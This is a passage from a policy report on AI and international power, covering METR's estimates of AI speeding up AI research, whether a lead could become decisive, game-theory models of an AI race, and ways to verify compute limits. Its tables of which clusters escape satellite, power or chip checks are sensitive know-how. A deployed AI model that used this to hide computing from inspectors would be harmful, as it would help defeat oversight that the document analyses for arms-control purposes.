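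A smaller threat might be more believable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers need enough capacity to still have a choice, without trying to be self-sufficient or cutting valuable ties. The Dutch government, for instance, could delay approval for some of ASML's exports until Washington guaranteed notice before any future cutoff. The United States would lose little by agreeing, and 30 days' notice in June would have given customers time to move their most important work to another model.

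## Would a lead in AI let one country dominate the rest?

Middle powers can bargain over chips and energy only while the countries ahead in AI still need something from them. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to bargain, because nobody could stop it from taking what it wanted. The argument that a lead in AI could grow that large has four steps:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up.
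2. The country in front speeds up first, and a lead of months grows into a gap that its rivals cannot close.
3. That country uses its better AI to build new weapons or to disable its rivals' defences.
4. The new weapons work so well that a nuclear-armed rival can no longer retaliate.

The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the leader could dominate most of the world without completing the fourth step.

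### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on how fast AI development is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a small team examine Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

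*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

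METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI's help alone would multiply it by about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7. They now expect that sometime in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

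Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A foreign government that can test only public models might therefore notice it late.

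Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past their early-warning threshold, but agreed that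 the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Most of these measurements cover tasks with clear answers, and AI may be much worse at research that has none. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether frontier AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The results are early, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. The results are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if it cannot yet choose good questions by itself.

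### Whether a lead of months would grow

Faster research at Anthropic doesn't by itself lengthen the American lead in time. If Chinese labs speed up in the same way seven months later, they will still be seven months behind. But the gap in ability will be larger, because a lab working at twice the old speed makes 14 months' worth of progress in seven.

The gap between the leader and a rival would grow much more if progress kept accelerating. Suppose the leader needs six months to build its next generation of models, and each later generation takes 70% as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path, seven months behind. After 18 months the leader has finished six generations and the rival two. If every generation instead took six months, the leader would have finished three and the rival one.

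Nobody knows whether progress would keep accelerating like this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research work, which adds to total research effort and so produces still better models. METR's findings convinced him that better models add much more research work than he had thought. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could make extra AI workers less useful. He thinks that a twofold speed-up without such a bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a bottleneck could still appear a little later. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power would probably hold back China more than the United States, which has several times as much.

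Rivals also have ways to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. They cite a five-level security scale on which only level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most experts place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to level four or five. A thief with enough chips and skilled staff could erase the leader's advantage in a day. Distillation is slower but requires no break-in. If extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, catching up will be easier than pushing ahead.

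So far no AI developer has moved far ahead of the rest. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete for the best public model, and Chinese labs were about as far behind in April as they had been on average since 2023. The prediction could still come true, and a gap may be growing among unreleased models.

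The difference between METR's two estimates, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together, may not reflect such a gap. Bot Mutiny reports METR's other explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating its later gains, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

### From better models to stronger armed forces

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Mazarr, think AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. If so, a country with AI at level 30 might overpower one with AI at level 15 but not one at level 29. Some people who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine instead a level of AI that defeats everything below it.

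They also draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023), a historical study of how electricity changed warfare. Electricity is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies strengthen armed forces slowly and often indirectly, by making the wider economy more productive. Armed forces gain most when they can draw on a broad industrial base in the technology.

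If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in models will matter less than how many factories, engineers and officers can put the models to use. A model can improve a drone's design, but an army still needs factories to make thousands of drones. China, the world's largest manufacturer, might build more weapons with a slightly worse model than the United States could with a better one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, likewise compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that its use in safety-critical work will trail invention by decades. In a version of this view that takes account of recent progress, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI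 might discover a drug in weeks, but the clinical trials would still take years.

The comparison with electricity has limits because advanced AI, unlike electricity, might design its own equipment and train people to install it. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A government that feared defeat would also skip many of the trials and approvals that slow adoption in medicine. But robots would have to improve a great deal before factories could run this way, and a rival would probably see the factories being built.

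Cyberattacks fit the historical pattern least well, because a program that breaks into computers needs no factory and an attacker can use it against thousands of targets within hours. A country with much better AI will therefore probably be able to coerce others by attacking their computer networks well before it can defeat them in battle.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would fail

Neither the United States nor China could completely dominate the other unless it could stop the other from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could weaken deterrence. It could help analysts find submarines and missiles that now survive by hiding. Swarms of autonomous weapons could then destroy them or cut them off from their commanders. AI could also give leaders less time to think in a crisis and make an accidental war more likely, which would endanger both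 sides without giving either an advantage.

A disarming attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To have a 99% chance of destroying every weapon, an attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole attack without giving it away. Its odds would be better if one cyberattack could block every launch order at once, so the security of command systems may matter more than the number of warheads.

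*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might attack a nuclear arsenal to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no positive reason to think deterrence would fail.

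A government might start a war to stop a rival from dominating it through AI, even if the danger were not real. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Officials cannot count AI as they count missiles, so two governments could assess the same crisis and both expect to win. Leaders who now regard superintelligence as science fiction might risk war if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

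### What dominance by one country would change

Rendall and colleagues describe the rise of a dominant state as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, *anarchy* means that no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself with its own forces or with allies. In a *hierarchy*, one state can give orders that the others must obey. Weaker countries can now unite against a threatening power or seek protection from its rival. Neither would help against a state that could defeat all the others at once. Every other country would depend on that state's goodwill, as in Pettit's example of the kindly master.

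Rendall and colleagues think that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, so the leading state's own citizens might not be safe either. A government would have to keep control of its AI to dominate anyone. A sudden burst of self-improvement by the AI could produce a decisive advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the government more likely to lose control, so perhaps nobody would end up with the advantage.

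They use a simple game to show how such doubts affect the decision to race. The numbers only rank the outcomes by how good they are for the country that is choosing.

| Assumptions | Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner dominates, and racing adds little danger | Race | 4 | 2 |
| | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Dominance is doubtful, and racing is dangerous | Race | 3 | 1 |
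| | Hold back | 3 | 0 |

Under the first assumptions, racing is better whatever the rival does. Under the second, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. Racing is still never the worse choice, so doubts about dominance are not enough to justify restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum must also claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They find this plausible partly because they think neither country has yet committed to a race.

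### Power through control of access

A decisive military advantage from AI is still a forecast, but companies and the US government already decided several times in 2026 who could use the best models and when.

On 7 April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones, the company gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that the model scored about 161 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical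 advantage in finding them was unclear.

The general public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By July, the British government's AI Security Institute was testing a later version of Mythos with its cyber safeguards off, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). So the organisations Anthropic chose, and later at least one allied government, could study threats with a tool most of the world could not use.

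Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction, because if it had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers could have used the model before anyone had fixed the flaws it could exploit. But a private American company chose who would get the head start, and the countries it left out had no say. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos in June, even the chosen organisations learned that their access depended on Washington.

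The most striking case so far concerns encryption. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, reports that while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

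Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. Governments that Washington did not brief had only the public statement, which did not identify which of their systems were at risk.

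Keeping the details of these weaknesses secret protects people in every country, because criminals could also use them. Any government can adopt the newer standards, since they are public, and there is no evidence that the United States has used the weaknesses to spy on anyone. But replacing a country's encryption takes time, and it doesn't protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded and might later decrypt. A government that knows what is weak can fix its own systems first while it reads other countries' messages. If the weaknesses make this practical, knowing about them gives the United States power over those countries, whether or not it uses that knowledge.

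The advantage will probably be temporary. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too. If a Chinese lab is seven months behind, it might find them around July 2027, just after the mid-2027 deadline Anthropic and OpenAI have set for their own switch. It might take longer, since the models that found them haven't been released. Better models may find other weaknesses, and the country that hosts the leading companies would usually hear about those first as well.

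### Signs that a lead is becoming decisive

Governments could look for evidence on each part of the argument.

| Question | Sign of a decisive lead | Sign against one |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI research still accelerating? | The pace keeps rising even when compute grows slowly | The pace levels off because experiments need more compute |
| Is the lead growing? | The Chinese lag rises well above eight months, counting unreleased models | Chinese labs keep matching American models after about seven months |
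| Does better AI bring military power? | The leader repeatedly breaks into well-defended networks, or its weapons production surges | Countries with slightly older models defend themselves successfully |
| Is nuclear deterrence weakening? | The leader can track hidden submarines reliably | Submarines stay hidden from the best AI |
| Does access give control? | Countries must make concessions to get models or warnings about flaws | Warnings reach all governments together, and open-weight models catch up quickly |

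The gap between unreleased American and Chinese models would give the earliest warning, but outsiders can't measure it. METR's assessment covers one American company, and its most informative evidence is secret. Each government would need similar access to the other country's labs to know how large the gap is.

Evidence about submarines and network attacks would probably come late, because a government that can track its rival's submarines would want to hide it. The rival would then have to choose, as under MAIM, between acting on uncertain evidence and acting too late.

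## Would rival states keep an agreement, and could they check each other?

An agreement to limit AI would spare both governments that choice, but only if each expected the other to keep it. That depends on what a country could gain by cheating and on whether its rival would find out in time.

### Two pictures of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of an AI race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number shows how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second shows how good it is for China. The numbers are illustrative.

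People who think an agreement is hopeless usually have a *prisoner's dilemma* in mind.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the first of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's two cases, each country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if neither raced. Signing a treaty would not change this, because each country would still gain by breaking it.

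In a *trust dilemma*, holding back together is better than winning alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now neither country wants to cheat a partner that is keeping its word. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result, so both could end up racing out of fear. How much they need to trust each other depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. If *q* is the probability that China holds back, the United States expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 50%.

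The numbers in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The paper starts from what people who want to race already believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. If so, a race invites the attacks that MAIM predicts, and losing control of such an AI would be a disaster for its makers too. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy. Racing makes all three dangers worse because it rewards speed and secrecy.

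This is a good answer to someone like Aschenbrenner, who holds those beliefs. It is a weaker answer to a government that expects a useful but not decisive advantage from AI, because that government has less to fear from a race and may still gain from it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the disagreement to whether the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived risk of hurrying. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline approach to AGI and a faster one that spends less on reducing risk. If the benefit is greater, both will probably hurry. If the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, which the United States and China may not.

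### When the leader and the laggard would each pause

The two countries are also not equally likely to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this in a model with four variables:

- The *capability gap* is how far the leader is ahead, which affects each country's chance of winning.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0, if a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
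- The *cost of uncontrolled AI*, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both countries, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *Uncertainty*, *σ*, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, neither a lead nor extra speed guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues estimate from surveys of AI researchers that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses avoids causing one but progresses more slowly. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually, and the country in the lead is still more likely to be the one that does.

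Let *p* be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15 ÷ *σ*, which measures how much racing helps. If its rival pauses, a country prefers to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *p*) − 1.

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *p*) − 1.

Both thresholds fall as *p* rises, so the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, one of the cases Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas give these results.

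| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, if they are level | *C* of 1.6 or more | *C* of 8.9 or more |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Any *C* | *C* of 1.0 or more |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | *C* of 3.7 or more | *C* of 16.8 or more |

Suppose first that the countries are level. If *C* is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma and could settle into either a joint pause or a race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

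If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, both states still race when *C* is below 1.0. When *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.7 both pause, and they don't need to trust each other much, because the laggard knows the leader would pause regardless.

If the United States is well ahead, China is therefore the harder country to persuade. This fits Salib's view that China will refuse a deal that makes it permanently second. Reducing the winner's advantage would make China easier to persuade. If *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because China believed a promise to share the benefits, the laggard's threshold for joining a pause would fall from 3.7 to 2.3.

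The results also depend on how dangerous racing is. If the risk of catastrophe were 5% instead of 15%, two evenly matched countries would need a *C* of 2.9 rather than 1.6 to pause together.

Most people would say that human extinction is more than four times as bad as winning a race is good. A government that accepted the 15% figure and thought the catastrophe would likely be extinction should therefore want a joint pause. Neither government is seeking one, so they probably either don't believe the figure or don't act like the single, far-sighted decision-maker in the model. Roussel and colleagues recognise the second problem, noting that American leaders also have to win elections every few years.

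Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. They also count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of progress, but that order is no longer in force. Much of the American public is concerned too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

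### How good the checks need to be

Even imperfect inspections can change a government's decision. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it will build. But if inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to below 10%, holding back would be safer.

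Inspections can even make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. Using the numbers in the first table, a cheat can expect

4(1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*,

compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if *d* is more than one third. If winning alone were worth 30 instead of 4, however, *d* would have to be more than 93%. An agreement between countries that expect the winner to dominate the world therefore needs almost flawless inspections, while one that prevents smaller advantages can work with mediocre ones.

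Amodei would now support an AI pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). In a trust dilemma, a conditional promise like this can start cooperation, because the other side knows that if it holds back, its partner will too. But Amodei can make that promise only for Anthropic, and China would need one from the American government.

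### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: finding the AI chips that already exist, keeping track of new ones, and making sure that known chips do only permitted work. Finding existing chips is the hardest, especially if a small cluster is enough to break the rules.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs cooling towers that would look out of place on an ordinary building of that size. One automated system for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The table shows why this matters, assuming, as in the calculation for the MIRI draft treaty, that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

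| Cluster | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site, difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

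Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a fixed limit on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ FLOP. Someone could break the 10²⁴ limit with equipment that fits in a shipping container, which would not be recognisable in satellite images. Breaking the 10²⁷ limit within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, so governments would have a reasonable chance of noticing. But that limit, which MacAskill's plan also uses, would allow models as large as today's.

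Electricity records have similar limits. A 10-megawatt load that runs day and night is obvious to a power company, but it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A 0.1-megawatt load, enough for 100 H100s, is hard to pick out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. Outsiders also need the power company to cooperate, and a government that was hiding something would not allow it.

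Sales records can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it had located data centres holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

One estimate is that a country might be able to conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters than this estimate suggests, because it uses public research and the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study. Spies and whistleblowers could also expose a project that satellites miss. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

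### Tracking chips and watching them work

New chips are much easier to track because few companies make them, the machines that produce them, or the memory they use. Factories could number each chip, and a register could record every sale and move. The register would miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

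To check that a chip is where its owner says it is, a trusted server nearby can send it a coded message and time the reply. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may just be busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this timing method as new but possible with existing technology, and video inspections of data centres as fairly well established. It suggests using export controls to test both methods before a wider agreement relies on them.

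Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what they are being used for. They could ask a developer to save copies of a model at several points during training, then rerun a short stretch of the training to see whether it gives the same result. Devices outside the chips could measure power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and using it to answer customers. Features built into the chips could report how the chips were being used, or stop them from working without a valid licence.

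These methods can detect misuse only of declared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that cheaters would still want to use monitored clusters, because those clusters contain so much of the available computing power. Monitoring would therefore be valuable even if some chips stayed hidden.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
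| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised clusters, and what the chips are doing | In use |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, constant electricity use | Small clusters, and whether the user is training AI | Usable where power companies cooperate |
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Older and smuggled chips | Feasible, but needs chipmakers' cooperation |
| Timed location checks | Whether a chip is near its declared site | What the chip is doing | Possible with existing technology |
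| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared equipment and tampering | What happens between visits | Deployable now |
| Monitoring inside chips | Forbidden training on declared chips | Undeclared chips and skilled tampering | Mostly prototypes |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that inspections take a lot of labour. It also cites a finding that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

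If governments didn't trust any of the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would work with today's technology, but it would also cut off everyone who used those chips for ordinary services.

### An inspection agency

Countries other than the United States and China would trust the results of these checks only if an international body ran them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear power, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three jobs.

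He would build it in five steps. National AI safety institutes would test frontier models, then share data and methods. Governments would turn the best practices into common standards. The new agency would check whether companies followed them, at first by comparing the companies' published policies with independent findings. It would try out inspections of data centres only after that.

To encourage countries to take part, Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to meet the agency's standards before it could import the most advanced chips. This would give the agency real influence over countries such as Brazil, but very little over the United States, which designs most of the chips. China would also become harder to influence as Huawei's chips improved.

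Critics object that governments broadly agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when the IAEA began but don't agree about the danger of AI, and that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that tests of AI models will provide evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model requires enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, even though software is intangible. He adds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

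This is a good answer for training, but a finished model is easy to copy. Barnett writes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but an AI inspector could watch a company erase a model and still not know whether another copy existed.

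Secrecy is the other difficulty. Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment, and a company would be even more reluctant to show its best methods to an inspector from a rival country. METR kept the right to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and an international agency could ask for the same right.

Governments would have to decide which facts inspectors need most. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three candidates: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic already publishes its own figures and plans to let embedded outside evaluators check them. An agency could collect the same figures from every developer without seeing any model's weights.

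Despite their deep distrust, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties. But AI chips are also in military and intelligence data centres, which rival governments are unlikely to open to each other unless they are very worried about AI. Belfield's plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing power, and he accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if that changed.

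### Why a compute ceiling wears away

A cap on computation weakens as training methods improve, perhaps faster than in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then do what once took

10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

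which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Barnett gives estimates of the rate ranging from three to 60 times a year, and this difference greatly affects how long a ceiling lasts.

| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP can match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 years |

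The highest figure is probably a misleading measure of progress at the frontier. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that it depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Other developers could then match those models with far less computation by using better methods that already existed. A treaty still has to account for this kind of catch-up, because a state that cheats could do the same.

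Hidden clusters also become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. If training a model now takes 100,000 chips four months, and efficiency improves sixfold each year, then in two years about 2,800 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave new evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that efficiency matters more than outsiders had assumed. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the compute used had usually been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

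A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any of those models, since each took less than a tenth of that to train. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop a developer from training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP today. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match that model under the ceiling in about two and a half years.

It is also becoming less clear which computation to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training, on a huge collection of text, once took 90% to 99% of the total. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training in reasoning and from using stronger models to produce training data. A developer could keep a small model under the limit while a much larger one did the computation-heavy work of producing its training data.

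Limits could instead apply to a model's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when computation grows, so a limit on it would cover gains that a compute ceiling misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself, which reveals more than counting chips does.

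Limiting compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which spending on compute drives much of this progress. If they are right, a compute ceiling would lose its effect more slowly than past rates of algorithmic progress suggest. But their model rules out the possibility that AI could keep speeding up its own research without more hardware, which is when a ceiling would fail fastest.

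An agreement that lasted more than a few years would therefore also need to restrict research, as the MIRI draft does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests checking training data for signs that another AI wrote it. Such checks would be less reliable than counting chips because inspectors would have to judge whether an idea or a dataset broke the rules.

### Preparations that would keep a pause possible

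Governments that don't want to limit AI now may change their minds later. Barnett and Scher recommend that they build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop dangerous AI development, before they decide whether to use it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could make it impossible to build one in time.

He sorts the obstacles by how easily governments could undo them. A government could reverse its refusal to allow inspections or reduce the political influence of AI companies. Collecting chips that had spread to thousands of owners would be difficult. Governments could not make researchers forget a more efficient training method, and once a dangerous model's weights were public, recovering every copy would be almost impossible.

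Barnett worries most that someone will develop a dangerous model at all. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once it existed, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones to control it, which he thinks might be too difficult.

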